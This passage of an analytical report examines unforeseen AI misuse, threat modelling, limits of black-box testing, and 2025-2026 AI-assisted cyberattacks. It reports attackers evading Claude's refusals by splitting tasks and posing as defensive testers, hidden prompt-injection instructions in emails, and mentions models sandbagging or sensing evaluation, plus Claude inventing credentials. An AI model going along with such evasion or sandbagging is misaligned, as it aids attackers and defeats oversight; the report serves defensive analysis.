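# Unforeseen misuse of AI by hostile actors, and the limits of black-box assessment

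## What does it mean for a misuse of AI to be unforeseen?

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Most concern today is about general-purpose models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, which can write text and software, analyse data and operate a computer for a user. Fraudsters, blackmailers and state-linked hackers already use them. Developers and governments have responded by listing the harmful uses they can think of, testing models for those uses and building defences against them. Unforeseen misuse is any misuse missing from those lists. Nobody can measure it directly, and a model's developers cannot determine its extent by inspecting the model, because inspection does not show them what the model can do.

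A case from drug discovery shows how a gap in such a list arises. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in North Carolina, builds machine-learning tools that search for new medicines. The organisers of Spiez CONVERGENCE, a Swiss conference series on chemical and biological arms control, invited the company to speak at the 2021 meeting about how someone might misuse such tools. "The thought had never previously struck us," Fabio Urbina and his co-authors wrote afterwards, in a passage that appears in King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). They then tried the idea on their own software. Within hours it had generated 40,000 structures that it predicted to be highly toxic, including a known nerve agent, though they made none of the compounds.

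*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, points out that the exercise showed how easily someone could redirect a medical tool toward harm. It did not show whether the new structures were toxic, because nobody synthesised or tested them. Nor was the exercise itself a misuse, because nobody involved meant any harm. More telling is that capable people had worked on tools of this sort for decades without once asking whether they could be misused. Urbina and his co-authors attribute this to training, because their field does not teach researchers to think about misuse and machine-learning research does not require it.

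Other speakers at Spiez had similar experiences. *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) reports that the question "What harm could your research do?" led many participants to rethink their work. It adds that researchers often miss the hostile uses of a project because they approach it with the beneficial results in mind. Shahar Avin, who studies risk mitigation at the University of Cambridge, told Chemistry World that the shock in the drug-discovery community surprised him more than the finding did. To someone in his field, reversing the tool's purpose was a natural experiment to run. Urbina himself spoke of "a blind spot in the scientific community". The same misuse was thus obvious to some experts and missed by others, so any useful definition of "unforeseen" has to specify whose foresight counts.

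### Whose foresight, and against what baseline

In this report, a hostile actor is a state, criminal group, terrorist group or individual who intends harm. Defenders are everyone whose job is to stop them: the model's developers, government agencies, and the companies and hospitals under attack. Defenders work from threat models, which are written accounts of who might attack, what they want, how they would do it and what stands in their way. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidance from the US standards agency, asks developers to write such accounts before they train a model. Each entry, which it calls a threat profile, consists of the malicious task, the actor, how the actor would use the model for the task, and how that use would cause harm.

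A misuse of AI is unforeseen if it was missing from defenders' threat models when it became possible. This definition is deliberately strict, so a misuse counts as unforeseen even if a novelist had described it or a specialist had mentioned it in conversation. Threat models are the documents that guide testing and defence. They inform a developer's safety framework, which is its published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. They also shape the safeguards, which are the refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring a provider uses to try to stop harmful use.

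Some misuses hardly deserve attention because the AI system adds nothing. Uplift is how much more harm an actor can do with an AI system than with the other tools available to them. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model, another attempts the same task with, say, only an internet search, and the difference between their results is the model's contribution. NIST applies its guidance only to the risk a model adds, which it calls marginal risk, and warns that harming the public usually requires a chain of tasks. A model may help with two of those tasks without making the hard one, often a physical task, any easier.

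Uplift also varies with the actor. A model that tutors a beginner through a task may give a national laboratory nothing. Brackmann and colleagues made a similar point about the Spiez case. An attacker could turn to established chemical weapons more easily than to new ones, so a tool that proposes novel compounds may add less to the threat than its output suggests. They also note that the existing treaty would still ban the use of any such compound as a weapon. To foresee a misuse, defenders must therefore judge both whether it is possible and whether it would make a difference, and they can get either judgement wrong.

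### The grid of known and unknown dangers

Risk managers often sort dangers with a grid named after Donald Rumsfeld, the US defence secretary who made its phrases famous. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) build the grid from awareness and understanding. Awareness is whether people have the danger in mind, and understanding is whether they have evidence about it or have verified how it comes about. The examples below apply the grid to AI.

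| | People understand it | People do not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| **People have it in mind** | *Known known.* Users get past a model's refusals with trick prompts that testers have already collected. | *Known unknown.* A model might give a novice real help toward a biological weapon, but nobody is sure how much. |
| **People do not have it in mind** | *Unknown known.* Drug-discovery software can propose toxic agents. Arms-control specialists understood such dangers, while the software's owners had never considered them. | *Unknown unknown.* AI agents that each seem harmless alone produce harm when they interact, in a way nobody had predicted. |

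Developers have already acted on the known unknown in the grid. In 2025, several released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. They had foreseen the danger but lacked the evidence to estimate its size.

Unknown knowns are the easiest to remove, since somebody already has the knowledge and the task is to bring the right people together. The Spiez organisers did that by sending an invitation and asking a question. Yet the category looks neglected. Yu and colleagues note that findings from neighbouring research, such as those on how models fail when real data drift away from their training data, seldom reach the people who write safety tests. They also found that 170 of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed cover known knowns.

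Once someone can describe an unknown unknown, it belongs in another cell of the grid, so every example comes from the past. The example in the grid follows a case cited by Yu and colleagues, in which several AI agents interacted in a test environment and harmful behaviour appeared that no one had scripted. This was not a misuse, as no hostile actor was involved, but it shows that tests can reveal behaviour their designers never specified, provided the design leaves room for it.

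One weakness of the grid is that the word "people" is ambiguous, and where a danger belongs depends on who fills in the grid. The Spiez case was an unknown known for the world but an unknown unknown for the company until the invitation arrived. A developer that fills in the grid alone will put too many dangers in the bottom right corner or, more likely, leave them out.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep ambiguity

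The grid sorts dangers by what people have noticed and understood. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) makes a separate distinction between AI and the fields where risk analysis developed, based on what an analyst can calculate.

When doctors test a new medicine that may damage the liver, they already know what liver damage looks like, how to detect it and how it affects the patient. They still need to learn how often it occurs at a given dose, which they can do by running trials with enough patients. An analyst in this position faces *risk* in the technical sense, meaning that the possible events are known and the probability of each can be estimated from data. Carpenter and colleagues observe that medicine needed more than a century to develop the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tools and reporting systems that make it possible to count side effects.

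The economist Frank Knight described a worse position in 1921. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, the analyst can list the possible events but has no sound basis for their probabilities. An attack with a biological weapon that an AI system helped to design is one example. Such an attack is easy to name, but there is no record of past cases from which to calculate a frequency, and experts who offer numbers are mostly relying on judgement.

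In *deep ambiguity*, analysts cannot list the possible events, let alone assign them probabilities. The economists John Kay and Mervyn King described this condition as "radical uncertainty" in 2020, and Carpenter and colleagues argue that analysts face it because of advanced AI.

A little arithmetic shows why the difference is more than one of degree. Suppose analysts list *n* misuses, treat them as mutually exclusive, and give them probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, with *p*₀ for the case in which no misuse happens. Probabilities over everything that could happen must add up to 1. If the list is incomplete, the true values add up only to

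*p*₀ + *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ = 1 − *q*,

where *q* is the probability of something off the list. Better data on the listed misuses will sharpen *p*₁ to *p*ₙ relative to one another and leave *q* where it was. An analyst can of course add a line that reads "anything else" and put a number beside it. The sum then comes out right, but nobody can work out how much damage that line stands for or which defence would shrink it. Carpenter and colleagues concede that some schools of probability would set up the mathematics differently, and name Bruno de Finetti's. It is hard to see how a different set-up would supply the missing descriptions.

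Whether a list of possible misuses is complete depends on how coarse its entries are. "Someone uses AI to break into computers" and "someone uses AI to make a weapon" together cover many attacks that nobody has thought of in detail, and a dozen such headings might cover nearly everything, so deep ambiguity seems rarely to be total. But defenders cannot do much with headings this broad. A hospital that wants to protect its records needs to know which system an attacker would go through, and people can list only a few of the possible attacks in that much detail.

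A 2024 exercise by the research organisation RAND, which Carpenter and colleagues discuss, shows how testing for one named misuse can leave unforeseen ones untested. Teams of researchers played hostile groups planning a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and the model made little appreciable difference to their plans. The result is dated, because models have improved a great deal since. But even at the time, the exercise did not test whether the same teams would have found some other way to do great harm with the model.

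Carpenter and colleagues sort catastrophes into those that nobody has imagined, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Events do move between these groups, and they propose pairing scenario writers with insurance underwriters to move events out of the unimagined group faster. They are arguing against what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future dangers only from past experience. For events that stay unimagined, the remaining defense is resilience, the ability to limit damage and recover whatever the cause of an attack.

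### Four ways to be surprised

Sometimes a misuse of AI is unforeseen because the attack is new in kind, and no threat profile describes anything like it. More often, probably, the attack is familiar but something else about it is unexpected. NIST lists three ways a model can contribute to harm: it can provide new methods, strengthen an actor's ability to commit existing harms, or increase the number of actors able to take part. Each corresponds to a kind of surprise, and a fourth kind concerns timing.

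A known attack can be unforeseen in its speed or scale. Fraudsters have long spent hours reading about a particular victim to write a tailored letter. Defenders who know this may still have assumed that an attacker has time to research only a few victims. If a model does the reading, everyone in a company can get such a letter on the same morning. The defenders' threat profile included the attack but underestimated its speed and scale. A large enough increase makes the threat different in kind, because a defence that relied on scarce labour stops working altogether.

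A known attack can also come from an actor whom defenders thought incapable of it, in which case their profile identifies the wrong actor. NIST notes that one capability can call for several profiles, giving the example that a criminal organisation and a state would use the automated discovery of software flaws differently. A defender who profiled only the state would describe the technique correctly but guard the wrong targets if the attacker were a criminal organisation.

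A known attack that arrives sooner than expected also counts as unforeseen under the definition above if defenders had expected the danger later and were not yet working against it. The four parts of a NIST threat profile do not include a date. To account for timing, NIST asks developers to forecast a planned model's abilities from comparable models already in use and to keep the list of profiles up to date. It cautions that the size of a model and the computing power behind it are only an imprecise guide to what it will be able to do.

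People can expect a misuse too early as well as too late. Participants at Spiez once worried that 3D printing would let people evade export controls by making their own equipment for chemical and biological weapons. When Brackmann and colleagues looked back in 2022, the technology had not developed as the participants had feared. A defender who treats every imaginable attack as imminent will spend money on many threats that, like this one, do not develop as feared.

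Only attacks that are new in kind involve deep ambiguity in the strict sense. Defenders could have listed the other surprises in advance, and often did, but with the wrong rate, actor or year. Ordinary forecasting can in principle reduce these errors. The 2018 report *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* was an early attempt at such forecasting.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People mean two different things when they call an AI model a black box. Understanding the difference requires a rough idea of how developers make a large model.

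A model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. The connections between units have strengths, called weights, which are numbers that start out close to random. In the first stage of training, the developer has the network predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm works out how each weight contributed to the error and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. This takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. In the second stage, the developer trains the model further on chosen examples and rewards good answers, which makes it helpful and teaches it to refuse some requests. The result is a very large file of numbers. Abilities such as doing chemistry or finding software flaws emerged because they helped the model predict text or earn reward. No programmer wrote routines for them, and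 no part of the file is labelled as containing them. They are spread across the weights in patterns that researchers can so far decipher only in part.

*Opacity* means that no one, including developers with access to all of a model's files, can read from its weights what it can do or why it acts as it does.

The other meaning is *restricted access*. An outside assessor may be unable to look inside a model because the developer does not allow it. The assessor can only ask questions and read the answers, as any customer can. Companies restrict access to protect trade secrets and prevent theft, among other reasons. But the barrier is a decision that the developer or a law could reverse.

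Restricted access and opacity can easily occur separately. A bank may keep its loan formula secret, but if the formula fits on one page, it would be easy to understand once published. An *open-weight model*, one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, is still opaque. A closed commercial model presents an outside assessor with both problems, and solving one does not solve the other. A regulator can order a company to open its files, but the assessor would still be unable to interpret the weights.

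*Black-box testing* means judging a model only by its outputs to chosen inputs. *White-box access* lets assessors inspect the model's weights and internal activity, or retrain it. Nobody can look up a model's abilities, so both kinds of tester must draw them out through prompting, tools or further training, which is called *elicitation*. The results can mislead them, because a model may do worse on a test than it could (*sandbagging*), and some models can tell that someone is testing them (*evaluation awareness*).

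Hostile actors also differ in their access. NIST advises testers to consider every level of access an attacker might have, from a limited internet connection to the code and weights. Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can have the highest level, so a criminal can inspect and retrain such a model, while a government assessor of a closed model may be limited to sending it prompts.

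## What have hostile actors done with AI, and how much of it was foreseen?

Since 2018, analysts have published forecasts of AI misuse with dates attached, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with what attackers did. The comparison is rough because forecasters mostly write in general terms, and because a warning can look like a false alarm if defenders act on it and prevent the attack. Public forecasts are also only a substitute for the threat models inside companies and agencies, which few outsiders see, but they are still the best record of what defenders expected and when.

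### What the forecasters expected

In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which predicted three changes over about the next five years. Existing threats would expand, because AI would take over work that had needed skilled people, allowing more actors to attack more targets more often. New threats would appear where AI could do things that no human attacker could. The typical attack would also become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems.

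Some of the 2018 group's detailed scenarios resemble what later happened. In one, criminals use machine learning to pick victims by wealth and willingness to pay, and in another, they automate their dialogue with the people they are extorting. A third, in which a cleaning robot carries a bomb to a finance minister, resembles none of the incidents below. OpenAI released its first GPT model four months after the group's report, and the group could hardly have pictured a single product, on sale to anyone, that would do most of these tasks.

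The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, makes narrower forecasts and attaches odds to them. It uses a government scale on which "almost certain" means a probability of 95% or more, "highly likely" 80 to 90%, "likely" 55 to 75%, "a realistic possibility" 40 to just under 50%, and "unlikely" 25 to 35%. How much a miss counts against the agency depends on these odds. If it calls ten independent events highly likely, we should expect one or two not to happen, and a single "unlikely" event that does happen is only weak evidence of poor forecasting.

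In January 2024, the NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, which covered the next two years. The NCSC judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving techniques that attackers already used. It sorted attackers into three classes, from highly capable states down to novice criminals and activists, and estimated how much AI would help each class at successive stages of an attack. It expected novices to gain most in social engineering, which means tricking people into handing over passwords or opening malicious files. For lateral movement, where an intruder spreads from the first machine to others on the network, it expected AI to give novices no help and everyone else minimal help.

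The assessors judged that more sophisticated uses were "highly likely" to stay with actors who had good training data, expertise and money. Their argument relied heavily on the need for training data. To get malware that security filters would miss, an attacker would have to train an AI system on high-quality examples of working exploits, and it was only "a realistic possibility" that even highly capable states had enough of them. The assessors added that these barriers might matter less as better models spread. They also assumed no breakthrough in the technology and advised readers to keep that assumption under review.

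Sixteen months later, the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* treated data as a barrier only for the top tier of states. The agency was "almost certain" that most other groups would use or repurpose commercial and open-source models. It thought skilled criminals were highly likely to work on getting around those models' safeguards and on adapting the AI-enabled tools that security firms use to test their clients' defences. The most significant development was highly likely to be AI that helps find and exploit software flaws. The agency considered fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" by 2027 and said skilled people would have to stay involved. It expected more and better versions of existing attacks rather than new kinds.

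The same document contains an unusual sentence: "Technical surprise is likely." On the agency's own scale, "likely" means a 55 to 75% chance, in this case of something not on its list. This is an official estimate of something close to *q* from the previous section.

Forecasts grew more urgent in 2026. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would fundamentally transform both attack and defence in cyberspace. "The timeline is not years, it is months," the alliance wrote (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). At about the same time, according to Computer Weekly, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that attackers would "likely" use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in ageing technology at scale across critical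 infrastructure.

By November the agency had gone further, calling it "highly likely" in its annual review that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical national infrastructure by 2028, according to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026). (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) The agency also thought it highly likely that China, Russia and other states would use AI routinely in cyber operations by then. But in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of that review, the NCSC judges that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, and highly likely to change how fast and how widely they pursue it.

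### Extortion and espionage in 2025

Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, described an early case of heavily automated crime in *Detecting and Countering Misuse of AI* (August 2025). A criminal used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, to attack at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The agent automated reconnaissance, harvested login details and helped the criminal break into networks. It then helped decide which data to copy, worked out ransom amounts from the victims' financial records and drafted the demands, some for more than $500,000. The criminal threatened to publish the victims' files rather than encrypting them. Anthropic said that such an operation would otherwise have needed a team.

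The same report described a ransomware seller who appeared unable to build a working product without Claude's help. It also described North Korean operatives who used Claude to get and keep remote programming jobs at large US companies, earning money for the regime. North Korea had run this fraud for years, but on a limited scale because each worker took years to train. Claude allowed people who could neither code nor write in English to hold these jobs.

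Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. It attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each intrusion. The attackers got past Claude's refusals by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks and posing as a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secrets it had stolen.

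These accounts all come from one company's view of its own customers. Anthropic could see the attacks because the attackers sent their requests through its service, and outsiders would need its logs to check its percentages. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own machines, no developer would have had logs of the attacks.

### The rise in the autumn of 2026

Security teams have long attacked their own networks to find weak points, a practice called penetration testing. In July 2026 an open-source tool named Artex appeared that automates much of this with commercial AI models. Criminals and state-backed groups took it up within weeks. ThreatRoundup's *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (2026) reports that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation dates malicious use to August at the latest, and that the code-hosting site GitHub stopped carrying Artex on October 8.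 By late November a search had found 8,427 Artex control panels exposed on the internet, 7,596 of them first seen after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and testers, but removing the tool from its main distribution site did not stop it spreading.

The best-documented victim is the European Commission. Martin (2026), in *European Commission confirms cyberattack, says hackers used AI tool*, reports that the Commission noticed the first signs on October 22 and confirmed the attack four weeks later, after Politico had reported it. CERT-EU, the EU institutions' computer emergency team, identified the attackers' AI tool as Artex. The attack disrupted personnel systems for more than ten days, including payroll, leave requests, medical reimbursements and translation, partly because the Commission took several services offline to protect them. The Commission found no evidence of a breach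 affecting staff broadly and knew of no ransom demand. It has not named the attackers or a motive, and the extent of the damage was still unclear on the day it confirmed the attack, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on internal systems* (2026).

On November 24 the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, with organisations in several sectors reporting them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The agency named Artex as the tool getting the most attention and listed five others. Attackers were combining such tools with cheap open models, or with commercial model access bought from illegal resellers. The agents worked faster than human attackers, searched more exhaustively, learned immediately from failure and cost little to run. They were also noisy and therefore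 easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that later tools might prioritise stealth.

The US warning followed on December 5. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) said that campaigns since at least October had hit critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement, and that AI had streamlined several phases, from reconnaissance to data theft. "Super intelligence" here means ordinary AI. A Trump administration executive order directs agencies to use the term, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The bureau drew on its own investigations and victims' reports, but named no victims or culprits and gave no count. People still chose the targets and supervised the tools, but an earlier FBI alert had described intrusions that went from first targeting to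 privileged access in under three hours.

Japan's numbers are the most striking, though they have the weakest link to AI. Its privacy regulator receives reports of personal data exposed through unauthorised access. It received 166 in April 2026, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October, according to the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), a summary of recent trends in such leaks. The daily average rose from about 5.5 in April to 10 in September and 52 in October. The total for the whole of the previous year was 1,256, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026).

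The regulator's summary doesn't mention AI. That link comes from press accounts such as Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), which attributes many of the attacks to AI tools. Double counting could also have inflated the figures in the months that matter. When someone breaks into a contractor that holds other companies' data, the contractor and each client may file a report, so one intrusion at a firm with fifty clients could produce 51 reports. A later Nippon.com headline, *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026), suggests that such cases were not rare. The figures also leave out banks, telecoms companies and government bodies, which could make the count too low. Something did change in October, and the timing fits the British and American accounts, but the fivefold jump in reports doesn't necessarily mean that there were five times as many attacks.

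### Scoring the forecasts

The table below marks a forecast as too early if the danger came later than predicted, and as too late if it came sooner. It marks a misuse as missing if no NCSC forecast mentions it. The last column gives the form of surprise, if any, from the four in the previous section: an attack new in kind, a known attack at an unexpected speed or scale, an unexpected actor, or unexpected timing.

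| Forecast | What happened | Score | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018: within about five years AI lets more actors attack more targets, more often | The clearest intrusion cases date from 2025 and 2026 | Right about the change, too early about the date | Timing |
| NCSC, January 2024: AI almost certainly raises the volume and impact of attacks within two years | The direction fits, but no count separates attacks that used AI, and the sharpest rise came in autumn 2026 | Probably right, a little early | Timing |
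| NCSC, January 2024: sophisticated use highly likely to stay with well-resourced actors | One criminal with a commercial model attacked at least 17 organisations in 2025 | Too late | Actor |
| NCSC, May 2025: criminals highly likely to repurpose AI tools made for penetration testing | Attackers took up Artex within weeks of its release | Right | Speed of spread |
| NCSC, May 2025: fully automated advanced attacks unlikely by 2027 | People still choose targets and supervise, but by September 2025 a model was doing 80 to 90% of the work | Right so far, narrowly | Scale |
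| Five Eyes, June 2026: the timeline is months | The NCSC dates a marked rise to September, the FBI dates campaigns to October | Right | None |
| NCSC chief, November 2026: a real prospect of an unprecedented rise in the coming months | Three weeks later the agency said a marked rise had begun in September | Possibly too late | Timing |
| NCSC review, November 2026: AI-powered ransomware on critical infrastructure highly likely by 2028 | The period has just begun | Open | |
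| No NCSC forecast | North Korean operatives used a model to hold programming jobs they could not otherwise do | Missing | Actor |

The scores somewhat overstate the forecasters' skill, because the broadest forecasts were the easiest to get right. AI was very likely to make cyberattacks more numerous over the two years. The January 2024 judgement about actors was more specific, and it turned out to be wrong.

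How badly the NCSC's assessment failed depends on how one reads it. It also said that "more advanced uses" were unlikely before 2025, and nothing described here contradicts that. But its restriction to well-resourced actors was a judgement about a two-year period, and the extortion case fell within that period. The error arose because the NCSC assumed attackers would have to train their own AI systems, and so asked who had the data. It saw that public models had already removed this need for simple phishing, but did not expect the same to happen so soon for the rest of an intrusion. The extortionist in 2025 needed only an account, because Anthropic had already trained the model for other purposes.

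The North Korean case was missing for a different reason, which was scope. Both early NCSC assessments cover intrusions into computer systems, and a worker who applies for a job, passes the interview and gets a company laptop has not intruded. The omission therefore doesn't show a lack of imagination at the agency, but an employer who took its threat model from these assessments would have missed the case too.

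The NCSC's May 2025 judgement on full automation is the hardest to score. It holds if "fully automated" means that no person takes part, since people chose the targets in the 2025 espionage campaign and still did in December 2026. But the fall in the human share of the work, from 100% to between 10 and 20%, may matter more to a defender than the share that remains. A group with enough skilled people for one intrusion could now supervise several, and the NCSC's wording gave little warning that this would happen within four months.

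### Is anything new except the speed?

The NCSC itself offers the main sceptical reading of the autumn attacks. "None of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel," it wrote in November 2026, and ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Richard Horne, the agency's chief executive, said the danger had grown "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us" but because flaws that organisations had long tolerated were now easy to find and exploit on a large scale. The annual review supports this. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting an internet-facing application, phishing, misusing a valid account, or exploiting a remote-access service.

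Old weaknesses can still do new amounts of damage, and a little arithmetic shows how. Suppose it costs an attacker *c* to search one system for a way in, the chance of finding one is *p*, and a break-in is worth *v*. The search pays when

*p* × *v* > *c*.

To use invented figures, if a skilled person costs $1,000 a day and one day's search in twenty finds a way in, the search is worthwhile only against victims worth more than $20,000 to the attacker. If an AI agent does the same search for $10, the threshold falls to $200. In this example, thousands of small firms and town councils that attackers used to ignore have become worth attacking, although none of their weaknesses are new. Many had no real protection except that attackers had little to gain from them. The NCSC makes the same point using a forgotten digital key, which might once have gone unnoticed for years but which an agent can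 now find in minutes.

There is also some evidence that the damage was limited before the autumn. The NCSC rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Faces a Cyber 'Perfect Storm' Driven by Tech Advances* reports that the previous review counted 204. But neither count separates out attacks that used AI, and the later one ends the day before the marked rise began.

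So the sceptical reading is well supported for the attacks that defenders have examined, but less so for all attacks, because defenders can examine only what they detect. The NCSC calls the current tools noisy. To use invented figures again, since nobody knows the real ones, suppose attackers made 100 noisy intrusions and 100 quiet ones, and defenders caught 90 of the noisy and 10 of the quiet. Then 90% of the recorded attacks would be noisy, although only half of all attacks were. If the quiet intrusions were also the ones that used new methods, the record would show few new methods even if attackers used them often.

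The dates hint at how far detection lags behind misuse. At the launch of the annual review on November 3, officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later the agency announced that exploitation had been rising since September. The FBI first warned about Artex in mid-November, about three months after the misuse began. National agencies took two or three months to describe these attacks publicly, even though the attacks were conspicuous and used a recognisable tool.

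The reading also doesn't settle who is attacking. The NCSC says the tools give attackers nothing that a typical hostile actor could not already obtain. That may be true, but the January 2024 forecast was wrong about people below that level, and Shaun Williams of the security company SentinelOne said of the Commission attack that AI tools now let attackers succeed "with less skill than ever before". Even known techniques pose a different problem for defenders when many more people can use them.

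AI can also find new flaws, though so far the public examples come mostly from researchers. ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026) reports that governments and companies hurried to install updates in late October 2026, after researchers using AI had found two critical flaws in a programming language behind some 70% of websites. In July, Anthropic had reported that one of its models found an attack on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. The annual review still judged AI more likely to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities, but that doesn't rule out hostile actors doing what researchers have already done. By December the agency had published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

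An attack can also combine old parts in a new way. The FBI describes AI agents that rapidly link several minor configuration mistakes to gain administrative control of a system. A defender who fixes the most severe mistakes first may leave all of these minor ones in place. The FBI also warns that attackers can hide instructions in an invoice or a customer's email, and that a company's own AI tool may carry them out when it reads the text. This is about the closest the official warnings come to a new kind of attack, because its target did not exist a few years ago. Yet Brundage and colleagues had already predicted attacks on AI systems in 2018, and the NCSC named hidden instructions of this sort in May 2025.

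For the misuses on record, defenders' mistakes were mostly about the actor, the pace or the date, and seldom about the kind of attack. That is encouraging for forecasting, but it is little evidence about deep ambiguity, because a misuse that nobody has thought to look for would not be on record.

### Persuasion is harder to score

Besides cyberattacks, Brundage and colleagues worried about disinformation that AI would tailor to each voter and deliver on a mass scale. The NCSC's 2025 assessment excludes influence operations, and there is no series of incidents to compare with the forecast. One experiment offers evidence on whether such persuasion is possible, but researchers ran it for a benign purpose, so it is not a case of misuse.

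In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Science, 2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 Americans each talk with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. The chatbot answered the reasons each person gave for believing it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. This was a hard test, because many psychologists had thought conspiracy theories nearly immune to argument.

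That partly supports the 2018 worry about tailored messages. The chatbot was arguing for something true, which someone spreading disinformation usually would not be, and the experiment does not show how well the same method would persuade people of something false.

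## Why can developers not list everything a model could be used for?

A safety framework depends on a list of dangerous abilities that the developer names in advance. One example, from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, is helping people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers do not test for abilities that nobody has named. Some gaps in these lists come from neglect, as at the drug-discovery company in North Carolina, and asking the right people would close them. Others come from how developers make models and what users do with them afterwards, and asking more people only partly closes those gaps.

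### Smooth averages and uneven abilities

In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Researchers call its average error the *loss*, or *perplexity* when they put it on a different scale. Loss falls very regularly as developers spend more. If *C* is the computing power used in training, the curve has roughly the form

loss ≈ *a* ÷ *C*ᵇ,

where *a* and *b* are constants that researchers fit to smaller models. Similar curves hold for the amount of data and the size of the model. With these *scaling laws*, a developer can estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it.

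*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) points out that this regularity does not extend to particular abilities. Its examples are old but clear. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got less than 1% of three-digit additions right. A version with 13 billion weights got 8% right, and the full model, with 175 billion, got 80%. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, DeepMind's Gopher stayed below 30% at every size under 6 billion weights and reached 60% at 280 billion. Google's program-writing models barely improved over a hundredfold increase in size, then went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when their size doubled.

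A model's loss can improve smoothly while specific abilities jump suddenly, because the loss is an average over everything in the text. If addition makes up one millionth of the text, a model could go from very bad at addition to perfect, and the average would move by only about a millionth of that improvement, too little to see on a graph. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to the weather, where daily conditions are harder to predict than seasonal averages. They also say it is unclear when or why the jumps happen.

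### Are the jumps real?

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from the way researchers score the tests. An addition counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, and the digits are independent, it gets a three-digit answer right with probability *p*³. GPT-3's scores of 1%, 8% and 80% then correspond to values of *p* of about 22%, 43% and 93%, which rise fairly steadily. When Schaeffer and his co-authors rescored arithmetic tests with partial credit, the curves became much smoother.

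They are probably right about many of the early examples. But this helps defenders less than it seems to, because most attacks are all-or-nothing too. An intruder who completes 30 of the 32 steps needed to reach a company's research files from the internet does not get the files. The harm depends on the chance of completing every step, which can rise sharply even when skill at each step improves only gradually.

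Steady progress on the separate steps of an attack could still warn a tester who measures each one, well before any model can carry out the complete attack. But the tester must already have thought of the attack and divided it into the right steps, so the finding of Schaeffer and his co-authors improves forecasts only for misuses that are already listed.

### The AI Security Institute's test networks

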